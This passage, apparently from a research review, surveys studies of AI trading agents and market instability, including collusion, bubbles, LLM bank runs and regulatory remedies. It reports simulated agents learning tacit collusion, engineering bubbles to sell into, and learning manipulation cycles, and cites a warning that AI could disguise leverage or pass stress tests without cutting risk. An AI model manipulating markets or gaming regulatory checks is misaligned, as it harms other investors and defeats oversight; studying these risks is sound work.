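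The claim that similar models lead to smoother prices also needs evidence. Policies that trade in the same direction at the same time place larger combined orders, which move the price further in Qiu and Han's own price equation. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, volatility rose with the share of language models even when the comments were neutral, though partly because the price was following jumps in the true value. In Kohli's market, volatility barely changed. Neither simulation let traders take on debt during a calm period, so the hypothesis is still open.

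In one planned experiment, Qiu and Han would test whether calm data can hide how alike policies are. They would compare two groups of agents whose forecasts differ by about the same amount on average. In one group, the agents would also turn market data into similar internal features before forecasting. Both groups would trade through a long calm period and then a series of large shocks. Qiu and Han expect the groups to behave alike until the shocks arrive, when the agents with similar features would start to make the same mistakes. If they are right, a regulator who compared forecasts only in calm markets would underestimate how likely the policies were to sell together.

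### Looking for AI in investors' holdings

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate how much shared AI errors could increase losses in real markets. They use a feedback term,

*r* = *s*ρβ / λ

where *s* is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is the correlation of their AI signals, β is the strength of performative feedback, and λ is the price impact of trading. Performative feedback here means that a wrong price changes what a company is really worth, for example by making it more expensive to borrow. With β at 0.28, shares that trade 10% below their true value lose 2.8% of that value by the next period.

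As with rounds of forced selling, the feedback multiplies an initial loss by 1 / (1 − *r*). Meng and Chen estimate *s* at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35. This range of *r* would make losses in a crisis 18 to 54% larger.

These estimates use data from quarterly reports that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The data cover 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. Meng and Chen found that the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.089 before the end of 2016 to 0.100 afterward. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

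But the reports don't reveal who uses AI, so Meng and Chen infer it in several indirect ways:

- They treat the end of 2016 as the start of the AI period. Anything else that changed around then, such as the growth of index funds or of a few giant technology companies, could also have made portfolios more alike.
- They count company filings that mention "artificial intelligence", which rose from 196 in 2013 to 7,648 in 2020. This shows how often companies wrote about AI, not how many investors let it choose their trades.
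- They measure a manager's openness to technology by how much of its 2013–2015 portfolio was in the 50 most widely held stocks. This may say more about a taste for large, popular companies.
- They base the 70% figure for AI use on the trend toward similar portfolios. But similar portfolios are also what their theory says AI will cause, so the trend can't provide separate evidence of both.

Meng and Chen try to rule out other explanations by controlling for index investing and company size. They also find that counts of other fashionable terms, such as "blockchain", don't predict the same pattern. These checks make their interpretation more plausible, but none involves observing an AI system making a trade.

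Meng and Chen's estimate of β is also uncertain because they base it on how long prices stay away from a measure of true value. They acknowledge that a gap could last because prices change what companies are worth, but it could also last because investors are slow to learn.

### Shared signals or shared debt

Forced deleveraging also makes funds sell together, so Meng and Chen looked for a way to distinguish it from shared AI errors. They argue that if funds use similar AI, their returns should be about as close together in a crisis as in calm times, because the models make the same mistakes in both. If forced deleveraging is the cause, returns should spread out in a crisis as funds cut their debts at different speeds.

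For managers Meng and Chen classified as AI users, the variance of the differences between returns was 8% higher in turbulent quarters than in calm ones, which was not statistically significant. For the other managers it was 41% higher, a statistically significant increase. Meng and Chen take this as support for the AI explanation.

The test is weak evidence. The sample has few turbulent quarters, so the test could easily have missed a real change among the AI users. The reports list the shares that managers own but not their debts, so they don't show which managers had to sell. Debt could also bring returns closer together, because when one fund has to sell, all the funds that hold the same assets lose money. And if the managers classified as AI users owned more of the same large companies, that alone would keep their returns close together.

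### Price impact and market depth

The feedback term has a more basic problem, because Meng and Chen interpret λ in two opposite ways. They define it as price impact, the inverse of market depth. A deep market can absorb large orders with little change in price, so its λ is low. They then show that λ falls as AI use spreads, because dealers can partly predict the AI traders' similar orders. By their definition, AI therefore makes the market deeper, but elsewhere they call λ market depth and say its fall makes the market thinner.

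This matters because λ is in the denominator, so the formula as written makes feedback strongest where trades move prices least. In the earlier formula for forced selling, by contrast, a larger price impact increases each round of losses. If a crisis doubled price impact, Meng and Chen's formula would cut *r* from 0.15 to 0.075, and the extra loss from 18% to 8%.

Moving λ to the numerator would not fix their main result. They argue that feedback grows faster than AI use because λ falls as AI spreads, but with λ in the numerator, a falling λ would make feedback grow more slowly. The estimate of 18 to 54% is therefore hard to rely on, even if their figures for AI use and correlation are right.

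### Simulated interventions

Meng and Chen's simulation makes the more usual assumption that price impact rises with volatility. It follows 500 institutions and 1,000 random traders for about 20 simulated years. The largest fall in the market was 13.8% when 10% of institutions used AI and the signal correlation was 0.3, and 39.8% when 90% used AI and the correlation was 0.7.

Meng and Chen predict, as Qiu and Han do, that a market dominated by similar AI will be calmer than usual in ordinary times. Meng and Chen's simulation gives little support for this. They describe ordinary volatility as similar across the settings they tried, but also report volatility up to 48% above its baseline when AI use and correlation were highest.

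They then tested three rules that a regulator might impose:

- Limiting the weight that institutions give to AI to 70%, with human judgment making up the rest, reduced volatility by 26% and also reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.
- Capping the correlation between AI signals at 0.5 brought a modest improvement.
- Slowing down trading made the market less stable. Fast AI traders withdrew, and slower traders could not replace them.

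The limit on AI works partly because Meng and Chen assume that each person's errors are independent of everyone else's. Real investors read the same news and copy each other, so human judgment would probably add less variety than it does in the simulation. The limit also requires people who can still judge an investment for themselves, a skill that people in the simulation lose as they rely on AI. The change to heavy AI use took about eight years, and reversing it took more than 15.

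## Experiments with learning agents in simulated markets

Researchers wrote the rules for most of the simulated traders in the previous section, including how they would react to a loss. Trained agents learn their reactions from training instead. When their orders also move the price, an experiment can test whether those reactions make the market less stable.

### A few learners and many

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) simulates the market for ten US stocks, one at a time. One large investor holds most of each stock, and its demand follows a formula estimated from the holdings US institutions reported between 1982 and 2021. One, two or five AI traders join the market, with combined wealth equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the stock's total value. Each period, each trader chooses what fraction of its money to put into the stock, from none to all, and earns a fixed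 interest rate on the rest. The traders can't borrow.

The traders learn by deep reinforcement learning. One neural network picks the fraction to invest, and a second predicts the return from that choice. Training uses these predictions to improve the first network's choices. The traders start with no information about how prices form, so during training they all invest random fractions at the same time to find out what works. Gufler and colleagues then turned off the random choices and tested the trained traders on 100 new price histories. For comparison, they calculated what rational traders would do if they knew exactly how prices form, including how their own trades affect prices.

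| | One trader with 1% | Five traders with 10% in total |
|---|---|---|
| Return per period, learners | 3.7% | −1.8% |
| Return per period, rational traders | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Change in volatility, learners | −0.6% | −3.1% |
| Change in volatility, rational traders | −1.0% | −4.6% |
| Price fall after a brief 1% rise in supply, learners | 0.995% | 1.005% |
| Price fall after a brief 1% rise in supply, rational traders | 0.97% | 0.85% |

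A single small learner does nearly as well as a rational trader. Five learners with more money lose 1.8% per period, when they could have earned interest by staying out of the market. They hold too much of the stock because they underestimate how far their own trades move the price. Five rational traders with 10% of the money between them each hold 29 percentage points less of their wealth in the stock than one small trader does, while the learners cut their holdings by only 7 points. A policy trained on recorded prices would make a similar mistake, but these learners made it even though the market responded to them throughout their training.

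Gufler and colleagues put much of the blame on the random trades that each learner makes during training, which add noise to the prices the others learn from. To test this, they trained one learner alongside four rational traders and another alongside four experimenting learners, then put both into the same market. When the five traders together held 10% of the stock's value, the learner trained with rational traders earned about 2.8% more per period than the other. The two learners differed only in their training, so this is good evidence that training conditions alone can change how well an agent trades.

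In a second comparison, noise appears less important. The five learners' returns were 3.0 percentage points below those of rational traders. Even when the other learners stopped experimenting, a learner in training fell 2.9 points short of the best possible response to them. Their experiments lowered its return by another 1.0 point. These losses total more than 3.0 points because a perfect trader would earn 0.9 points more against learners than against rational rivals. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of the learning problem, including a tendency to react to details irrelevant to returns.

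The learners still made the market calmer than it was without them. The one sign of instability came in the supply test, where the price fell slightly further with five learners than with no AI traders. The extra fall was only 0.005 percentage points, and it varied considerably between stocks. The test was harder for the learners because the supply of shares never changed during their training. They took the lower price to mean that other investors wanted the stock less, while the rational traders knew that the supply would return to normal. So when an event was missing from the training data, the learners failed to buy during a brief dip, but they did little to deepen it.

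### Agents that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price soon reflects it and their profits are small, but they can share a larger profit, as a cartel would, if they all trade lightly.

The speculators in the experiment are Q-learning agents. Each keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation, and updates an entry after each trade. The agents trade alongside random traders, a market maker who sets the price, and long-term investors who don't react to news. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

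In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reports that learning agents in simulated markets earned profits well above the competitive level when there was very little random trading or a great deal of it, but not in between.

With little random trading, an unusual price move shows that someone has traded too heavily. The agents learn to trade lightly as long as the price stays within a certain range, and to trade aggressively for a while if it leaves that range. Each agent does better by trading lightly, because trading heavily sets off this costly period. Heavy random trading hides such price moves, but the agents still learn to trade lightly, for a different reason. When an aggressive trade loses money by bad luck, the agent lowers that trade's value in its table. Agents experiment less as training goes on, so it may never try the trade again and learn that the value is too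 low. Goldstein calls the first result "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Either way, the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information about the asset's value. The calm-sample account describes a different harm, in which quiet data lead a policy to take larger positions. In these experiments, agents in the quietest markets trade less on what they know, because quiet prices make it easy to notice when a rival trades more aggressively than the others.

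### Agents that steady prices or ride bubbles

In 2026, Dou and co-authors extended this research to bubbles. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, learning agents with imperfect information about an asset's value may fail to coordinate, which steadies the price, or may learn to ride the bubble together, which makes the price less stable. The outcome depends on the market they trade in.

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji also gave their agents the ability to plan. A few informed speculators trade in a market where some investors buy because the price has risen. The speculators could buy together to push the price up, wait for the trend-followers to join in, and then sell to them. This is hard to sustain because once a bubble is large, each speculator would gain by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can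 do little to punish a speculator that deviates from the plan.

Planning agents learned a scheme that agents reacting only to past results did not. In Goldstein's account, the planning agents start from a real rise in the asset's value, push the price well above that value, and then sell until the price returns to it. Aldridge and Krawciw report that planning agents do this when trend-following is strong.

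This result is closer to the strong claim than the earlier collusion result, because the agents' own trading creates both the bubble and its collapse. But these agents profit from the crash they cause, whereas a policy trained on a misleadingly calm sample would fail to predict it.

Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people do, because the algorithms can't tell a laboratory from a real market. But the results may still not carry over, because the agents learned to exploit trend-followers that the researchers had designed, and real trend-followers might stop buying after a few losses.

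### Language models in a bubble experiment

Language models are already trained on human writing, so researchers can test them without first letting them trade for thousands of periods. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used language models in a version of a 1988 experiment in which people trading a simple asset produced bubbles. They tested fourteen models, usually with 20 copies of one model in each market and sometimes with 12 copies each of two models.

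After three practice periods, the agents trade for 20 periods. Each starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% per period, and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the organizers buy back all shares at a fixed price. The average dividend is 0.7, so a share is worth 0.7 / 0.05, or 14, in every period. Any large gap between the price and 14 is therefore due to error or speculation.

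In each period, all orders go into a single auction, which sets the price that allows the most trades. Before placing orders, each agent writes down its plans and what it has learned, and it can read these notes in later periods.

Bubbles formed in some of the markets. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, they wrote in their notes that they were buying because the price was rising and planned to sell before it fell. The bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui added instructions that discouraged such habits, and grew when the instructions encouraged them. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons might not be what drives its trades.

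The agents couldn't borrow, but they had plenty of cash to drive up prices in a bubble. An agent that never traded would finish with an average of about 358 in cash, more than six times what its four shares were worth. Its cash would grow whatever happened to the price, so the fall after a bubble wouldn't force anyone to sell.

Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models picked up these habits from human writing about markets. That writing covers many crashes, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training on data from a calm period. But it shows that agents can produce bubbles even when their training data describes earlier ones.

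### Bank runs among language models

A bank run can cause a crisis even without a bubble. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven language models in three simulated situations, which it calls FRAIL.

In the bank run experiment, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank or withdraw it. Those who stay until the end receive 1.114 for each unit deposited. The bank pays withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if its remaining assets are worth less than it owes. The bank can survive if depositors stay, but each withdrawal weakens it and gives the others more reason to withdraw.

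In debt rollover, a borrower owes money to eight creditors. The loans come due in four groups over seven rounds, and each creditor can demand repayment or extend its loan for another round. Some of the loans come due before the borrower's assets pay out. In crowdfunding, 15 investors decide whether to pledge one unit each to a project that needs 14. If the project doesn't go ahead, they get their money back.

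Every depositor, creditor or investor in a simulation is a copy of the same language model. The copies can't communicate, and they see only their own position and the previous round's totals. Fu and colleagues simulated each situation five times with each of the seven models, for a total of 35 simulations per situation. When the agents had no way to make commitments, 77% of the bank-run simulations and 83% of the debt rollover simulations ended in failure, compared with 23% of the crowdfunding simulations. Failure usually came early. In 26 of the 29 failed debt rollovers, the borrower defaulted before its first assets had paid out.

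No model was reliably safe. DeepSeek's bank survived all five times, but its borrower defaulted every time. Claude Sonnet's bank failed all five times, while its borrower survived three.

The bank can fail in this way even when every model chooses sensibly given what it expects the others to do. A depositor that expects the others to withdraw is right to withdraw first.

### Commitments that stop a run

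Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for the agents to commit to staying, which the simulation enforced:

- With paid commitments, the bank, borrower or project founder offers extra money to anyone who promises to stay. Nobody who accepts can leave early.
- With unpaid agreements, the same party asks for promises but offers no payment. Anyone who signs can leave after one round's notice.
- With coalitions, the depositors, creditors or investors organize themselves. Members can see how much the group has committed and can vote to show the total to outsiders. A member has to give notice before leaving and can't rejoin.

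The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid commitments | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Unpaid agreements | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalitions | 26% | 43% | 14% |

Paying depositors to stay helped less than asking them to stay, because each promised payment adds to what the bank owes. The bank therefore made few offers, and fewer depositors committed to staying. Without payments, promises could spread more widely. In one run, a depositor that had made no promise cited the total committed by others and put its chance of withdrawing at 5%.

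Early promises seemed to matter most. When agents committed more than 45% of the money in the first three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a model inclined to stay is also more likely to promise to stay.

Results with coalitions also varied sharply between models, which the average does not show. Five of the seven models avoided every bank failure. All nine failures came from the two GPT models, whose banks survived in only one of ten runs. The stability of a market that relied on coalitions would therefore depend heavily on which models its participants used.

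Fu and colleagues chose parameters that made both survival and failure possible, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. When they tested four of the models in easier conditions, only 3 of 20 banks survived, compared with 1 of 20 for the same models in the original conditions. The problem therefore doesn't depend on one exact choice of parameters, although the easier conditions still allowed failure.

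Using one model for every role probably makes the agents' decisions more alike than they would be in a real market. With only five runs per model, a model whose bank fails every time could still have a true survival rate of up to 45%. Coalitions and unpaid agreements differ by only one bank failure in 35 runs, which is too small a difference to show which works better.

The bank runs began without bad news from outside, but the simulation creates small shocks of its own, so the runs don't establish the strong claim. Each depositor states a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation uses it to draw the depositor's action at random. If all 15 depositors state 5%, there is a 54% chance that at least one withdraws in that round. The bank's fragility is also built into the simulation, because the models don't decide how much the bank borrows or how much cash it keeps. FRAIL is good evidence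 that cautious agents can turn small shocks into a collapse, but it can't show that calm training made the bank weak.

### Agents that profit from instability

A trained policy could also destabilize a market because it has learned that instability is profitable. Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, illustrated the difference with two imaginary algorithms, Val and Flo, in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024).

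Val looks for assets whose price differs from their true value. During a long stable period it beats human traders, so investors give it more money. As more money follows the same strategy, profits shrink and Val needs more leverage to keep up its returns, which makes a sudden change more damaging. Hall based this scenario partly on LTCM, and he notes that the fund's value-at-risk calculations left out data from earlier turbulent periods such as 1987. LTCM is therefore an example of people relying on data from a calm period, though Hall doesn't estimate how much less the fund would have borrowed if it had used a longer sample.

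Flo predicts what other traders will do. It may learn that it earns most when others have to sell, and so start to make shocks worse. This behavior could stay hidden on ordinary days. Hall presented both algorithms as a thought experiment about future systems and said he had not seen anything like this in the market.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes an agent that behaves somewhat like Flo. It is a small neural network that trades against 20,000 simulated investors, who are more likely to buy when the price has risen over the past five days. The researchers trained it with an evolutionary method, which tries many versions of the network and builds new ones from the most successful. The only reward was the value of the agent's portfolio after 2,000 trading days.

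The agent learned a cycle that lasted about 222 days. It bought heavily for 26 days, then spent 38 days placing buy and sell orders at the same time, which pushed the price up in this market. It then sold over about 130 days and waited 28 days before starting again. Across 20 test runs, it completed 8 to 11 cycles per run and made an average return of 37.7%, which is only about 4% a year with 250 trading days in a year.

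When Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of placing buy and sell orders together, the agent still completed nearly eight cycles and earned slightly more. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycles continued even without trend-following investors. Prices in that version swung by only about 2%, so the agent caused regular booms and busts but nothing close to a crisis.

The result depends on how the size of an order affects the price. In this market, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much, so small orders have a large effect for their size. Zhou and colleagues find that the cycles disappear if the price moves in proportion to order size. However, they contradict themselves about whether the market would be stable under that rule without the agent. They describe it as always stable in their summary, but later as unstable when investors follow trends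 moderately strongly.

Adding crises to the training data would probably affect Val and Flo differently. Val would train on what happens to a highly leveraged fund in a crisis and might learn to borrow less. Flo would get more practice at profiting from forced sales, so this fix for calm training data could make manipulation worse.

### Overpricing without leverage

Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, prove mathematically that two agents can learn to push prices up without planning a crash. One agent, a market maker, decides how far each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. The other, a trader, decides how much to buy or sell. Neither can borrow or sell assets it doesn't own. Outside shocks also move the price.

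Each agent tries to increase the value of its cash and assets at the current price. Trades take place at the expected next price, so neither agent expects to gain from the trade itself. What remains is the effect of price changes on the assets they hold:

expected gain = expected price change × assets held

Both agents own some of the asset, so a higher price makes both of them look richer. They learn to let purchases raise the price more than sales lower it. If a purchase happens with probability *p* and raises the price by a fraction *u*, and a sale lowers it by a fraction *d*, the average growth in overpricing per trade is

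*p* · log(1 + *u*) + (1 − *p*) · log(1 − *d*)

Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely, but a purchase raises the price by 1% while a sale lowers it by 0.5%. The price then rises by about 0.25% per trade on average, and after 100 trades it is typically about 28% too high.

Foscari and colleagues prove that a standard learning method leads the agents to such strategies, whether they optimize for the next trade or for long-run wealth. The incentive to adopt these strategies doesn't depend on the size of outside shocks, so adding turbulent periods to the training data would not remove it.

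The agents' gains exist only on paper, since the total amounts of cash and assets never change. In the model, no lender asks for repayment and no investor withdraws money, so nothing forces the price back down. The proof therefore explains how overpricing can build up, but not how it would end in a crisis.

### A test that would isolate calm training

To find out whether training in calm periods causes instability, an experiment would have to vary separately whether the training data include crises and whether the market responds to the agents' trades.

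An invented example with five funds shows what to measure. Each fund has equity of 10 and chooses a leverage of 3 after calm training, or 2 after training that includes crises. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%, and lenders make each fund sell until it is back at its original leverage. In the market that responds to sales, each unit sold lowers the price by another 0.2%. The earlier formula for forced selling gives a total price fall of 7.5% with leverage of 3 and 3.75% with leverage of 2. The table shows roughly how much of its equity each fund loses.

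| | Market ignores the funds | Market responds to the funds |
|---|---|---|
| Calm training | 9% | 22.5% |
| Training that includes crises | 6% | 7.5% |

When the funds' trades don't affect the market, training in calm periods makes the funds lose an extra 3% of their equity, all of it because they borrowed more. When their trades do affect the market, they lose an extra 15%. The 12-point difference comes from the funds' effect on the market, which the experiment needs to detect. Repeating the second run without the bad news would test the strong claim, that the funds can cause a crisis on their own.

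In such a test, the agents must be able to borrow. Their reward must also penalize risk, or both kinds of training would lead them to borrow as much as they can. The two sets of training data should be equally long. Crises also lower the average return, which gives even an agent that ignores risk a reason to borrow less, so a third set should have the same lower return but no crises. Every group should face the same sequence of shocks. Researchers should also repeat the training many times, because separate runs can produce quite different policies.

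The agents should also stop learning before the test. Otherwise they might learn to manipulate the market during the test, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of calm training. If manipulation learned in training is the main problem, agents trained on crises should do at least as much damage as agents trained in calm periods. Overpricing of the kind Foscari and colleagues describe should appear after both kinds of training.

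### How close the existing experiments come

None of these experiments compares agents trained on calm data with agents trained on data that include crises. Gufler and colleagues come closest, since they trained agents under different conditions and then tested them in the same market, but they varied the other traders rather than how calm the market was. Their agents also couldn't borrow and had no reason to avoid risk, so a lower estimate of volatility would not have led them to take larger positions.

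Dou and colleagues compared markets with different amounts of random trading, and a market with little of it is calm in one sense. To test the effect of training in calm periods, they would need to train agents in a quiet market and then move them to a noisy one. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests language models on a similar trading problem, but its market has no calm or turbulent periods. In each period, the asset's value is equally likely to be any of the same five numbers, so an agent's past experience is never unusually quiet.

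Other studies cover parts of the design. Zhang trained policies in calm conditions and then raised volatility without retraining them, but the simulated market did not respond to the agents. Barati and Hu varied how their inventory policies were trained, but changed the policies' design at the same time. In FRAIL and the manipulation study, the market responds to the agents, but neither varies how calm the agents' earlier experience was.

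Language models pose a further problem because their training data includes accounts of past crises. Researchers could still vary the market conditions a model encounters in the simulation. In Ouyang and Sui's market, for example, half the groups could practice with steady prices and half with a crash, before all of them go through the same 20 trading periods. The agents would also need to be able to borrow, and three practice periods would probably be too few.

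## Training methods and limits that could prevent it

The possible remedies act at different stages, from training to the crisis itself. Training a policy on real or invented crises can correct an underestimate of risk. Leverage caps and minimum reserves limit exposure regardless of the policy's estimates. Training in a simulator where sales move prices can teach a policy part of its own effect on the market, and emergency lending can stop losses from growing once selling begins. All of these remedies have drawbacks in calm periods, and most depend on information that data from calm periods do not contain.

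### Adding crises to the training data

A longer history may contain the missing crises, though older markets had different debts and traders. Engineers can also add invented crises to the data, but then they have to decide how often the crises happen. In the earlier example of a market with a 1% monthly chance of a 20% price fall, the correct position is 0.53 times the investor's wealth, while a policy trained only on calm data would choose 2 times. A policy trained with invented crises at half the true rate would choose 1.12 times. At twice the true rate, the asset would lose money on average in the training data, so the policy wouldn't buy it.

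In robust control, the engineer specifies a range of monthly crisis rates instead of a single rate, and the policy learns to do as well as it can under the worst case in that range. The result depends on the range chosen. Sixty crisis-free months are compatible with any rate up to about 4.9%, and a policy prepared for that rate would never invest. With 298 crisis-free months, the upper bound falls to 1% and the position rises from zero to 0.53.

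Such caution lowers returns while the calm lasts. In a year without a crisis, a position of 0.53 earns about 2.1% of the investor's wealth above the deposit rate, while a position of 2 earns 8%. An owner who compared the two policies after five quiet years would probably make the mistake of choosing the larger position.

Randomised training varies the simulated conditions so that the policy can't rely on one set of them. It seemed to help the inventory policies described earlier, but the usual method has a flaw. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, traced this flaw to how the simulator draws its random values. The simulator typically draws a value such as the average return once, at the start of each simulated history, and keeps it fixed to the end. The policy isn't given this value but can estimate it more and more precisely from the returns,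 so it learns to rely more on its estimate as time passes.

The effect is easy to calculate when returns follow a normal distribution. Let σ² be the variance of each return around the average, and τ² the variance of the averages that the simulator draws. After *t* returns, the best estimate gives the newest one a weight of

1 / (*t* + σ²/τ²)

If σ²/τ² is 25, the first return has a weight of 1/26 and the 225th has a weight of 1/250. A policy trained this way would respond to a change almost ten times more slowly after a long stable period than at the start, because its training included many different conditions but never a change from one to another.

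Mueller and colleagues propose letting the hidden value drift throughout each simulated history, so that the policy's estimate of it always stays uncertain. They compared this with training on fixed values in a simple investment problem where the average return switched from high to low partway through. The policy trained with fixed values did better before the switch because it had invested more heavily. Afterward it was slow to cut its investment, and it finished well behind. In a larger test on hedging, which means trading to offset the risk of an option, policies trained with drifting values also did better on real market data.

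This is good evidence that how an engineer randomises training matters as much as whether they do it. But the method protects only against the kinds of change the simulator includes. Mueller and colleagues also assume that the policy can't affect prices, so their training would not teach the policy what happens when it has to sell.

### Letting the policy's trades move prices

To teach a policy about its own effect, a simulator needs estimates of how far a sale lowers the price and how much everyone else would have to sell, both of which are hard to measure. In the earlier example of five funds with leverage of 4, each round of forced selling is 1.2 times as large as the one before. That ratio would be 0.6 in a simulator with half the true price impact, and 0.24 in one with the right impact but only a single fund. In both simulators the selling would die out, so leverage of 4 would look safe.

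An engineer can allow for this by training on a range of price impacts, including some much higher than any measured on an ordinary day. With the impact used in the example, selling by the five funds dies out if their leverage is below about 3.7. If the impact might be twice as high, their leverage has to stay below 2.8. Keeping to the lower limit because the true impact is unknown would reduce the funds' returns in every calm year.

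Training a policy alongside other learners would expose it to some of what other funds might do. But experiments by Gufler and colleagues showed that learners can still underestimate their price impact, partly because their exploratory trades make prices noisier for each other. The simulated traders may also behave differently from real ones. And a policy that learns how the market responds to it may use that knowledge to manipulate prices, as some agents in the previous section did.

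A more ambitious approach is to look for the performatively optimal model, the one that does best on the data its own deployment will produce, instead of retraining until the model stops changing. In the earlier example of a leverage rule that never settles, the market became turbulent when leverage passed 3, and the optimal policy kept leverage at exactly 3. If the engineer had the threshold slightly wrong and turbulence began at 2.9, that policy would raise volatility from 10% to 40%.

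Cautious trials in the live market wouldn't locate the threshold, because the market looks equally calm at every level of leverage below it. The engineer could find the threshold by exceeding it, but that would cause the turbulence. Otherwise, they could leave a margin. Leverage of 2.5 would give up a sixth of the return and stay safe as long as the true threshold was above 2.5.

### When other people bear the cost

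Even if engineers solve all of these problems, so that every policy accounts for the true odds of a crisis and the exact effect of its trades, each policy may still borrow too much, because its owner bears only part of the damage.

The five funds from the end of the previous section, which choose a leverage of 2 or 3, show how. Suppose that in three years out of four, their bonds earn 4% more than a safe deposit. In the fourth year, the same bad news lowers their price by 3% and sets off the same forced selling. The table shows one fund's average yearly gain as a share of its equity.

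| | Other four choose 2 | Other four choose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund chooses 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Fund chooses 3 | 5.9% | 3.4% |

The fund earns more with leverage of 3, whatever the others do. But when all five choose 3, each earns 3.4%, less than the 4.1% each would earn if all chose 2.

Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. If only one fund moves from 2 to 3, the price falls by 4.2% in a bad year instead of 3.75%, and the other four funds bear 40% of the extra losses. The table also leaves out everyone else who might lose money, such as lenders to a fund that can't repay, or workers whose employers can't get credit. Brunnermeier and Sannikov cite several earlier economic models with externalities of this kind, including some in which borrowing limits depend on asset prices.

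One response is to change what the policies maximise. If each policy counted the other funds' gains and losses as its own, only two of the five would choose leverage of 3, and the group would earn about 30% more than when all five did. The Bank of England has raised a similar idea in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. The letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), describes simulation work that could explore how trading agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

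However, no fund has a reason to adopt such an objective alone. If the other four stayed at 3, a fund that adopted it would drop to 2 and earn 2.9% instead of 3.4%. Someone would have to require all five funds to change and check that they had.

### Capital requirements and buffers

A capital requirement sets the least equity a firm must have for its assets, so it also caps leverage. A requirement of 25% caps leverage at 4. Brunnermeier and Sannikov found that a poorly set requirement can do harm, because it restricts firms in downturns but has little effect in booms.

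In the main example, experts normally have 46.8% of all wealth and leverage of 2.1, so a leverage cap of 4 would not restrict them. If losses cut their share of wealth to 20%, they would need leverage of 5 to keep all the capital. The cap would let them keep only 80% of it, and they would have to sell the rest to households. Experts could prepare for this by saving more in good times, but the fear of hitting the cap later may be too weak to make them do so.

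Brunnermeier and Sannikov therefore favor rules that push firms to build up equity in good times and that loosen in bad times. For example, a fund with equity of 10 and a leverage limit of 3 holds assets of 30. A 5% price fall leaves it with assets of 28.5 and equity of 8.5, so its leverage rises to about 3.4. If the limit stays at 3, the fund has to sell assets worth 3. If the regulator raises the limit to 4, the fund doesn't have to sell anything. A limit based on volatility tightens when prices become more volatile, so the fund would have to sell even more.

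They also argue that limits on dividends and bonuses should depend on the combined equity of all firms. When other banks are short of equity, a bank with plenty can weaken the system by paying some out, because that leaves less money to buy the assets those banks have to sell.

Their numerical experiments show how hard it is to get such rules right:

- Crude leverage caps often made people worse off overall. They encouraged experts to save, but also left more capital with households and reduced investment. Carefully targeted caps brought only small gains.
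- A mild limit on payouts helped slightly, while a strict one did harm. Crises became less frequent but more severe, because the extra savings raised asset prices and gave them further to fall.
- Insurance that paid experts only after extreme losses worked well when exogenous risk was 0.1%. At 1% it did little, raising the normal price of capital from 1.111 to 1.117.

These results measure only the welfare of experts and households. Brunnermeier and Sannikov point out that a regulator may also care about harm the model leaves out, such as harm to workers. If crises cause lasting unemployment, a cap that looks harmful in the model could still be worth having.

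Building buffers in booms also works only if the regulator can recognise a boom. Low volatility is one sign, but as the historical data showed, most warnings based on it would be false alarms.

### Caps, reserves and different models

Unlike better training, a fixed leverage cap works even if the policy's estimates are wrong. Lowering the cap from 4 to 3 would make the five funds' forced selling die out. But if bonds earn 4% above the deposit rate, each fund would give up income equal to 4% of its equity every calm year.

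A policy may also work around a cap. Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, warns in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI could find forms of leverage that don't count as leverage under the rules, or get a portfolio through a stress test without reducing its risk. For instance, a cap on borrowed money might not cover an option contract that gains and loses as much as a leveraged position, so the reported figures would look safe while the risk grew.

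A minimum reserve limits how far a firm can cut its slack, just as a cap limits how much debt it can take on. The operator of the server described earlier would need almost twice as many servers to guarantee recovery from an overload in which clients retry only once. For human skill, the reserve might be regular days on which staff work without the software, although they would work more slowly on those days. A reserve provides slack only if the firm is allowed to use it in an emergency.

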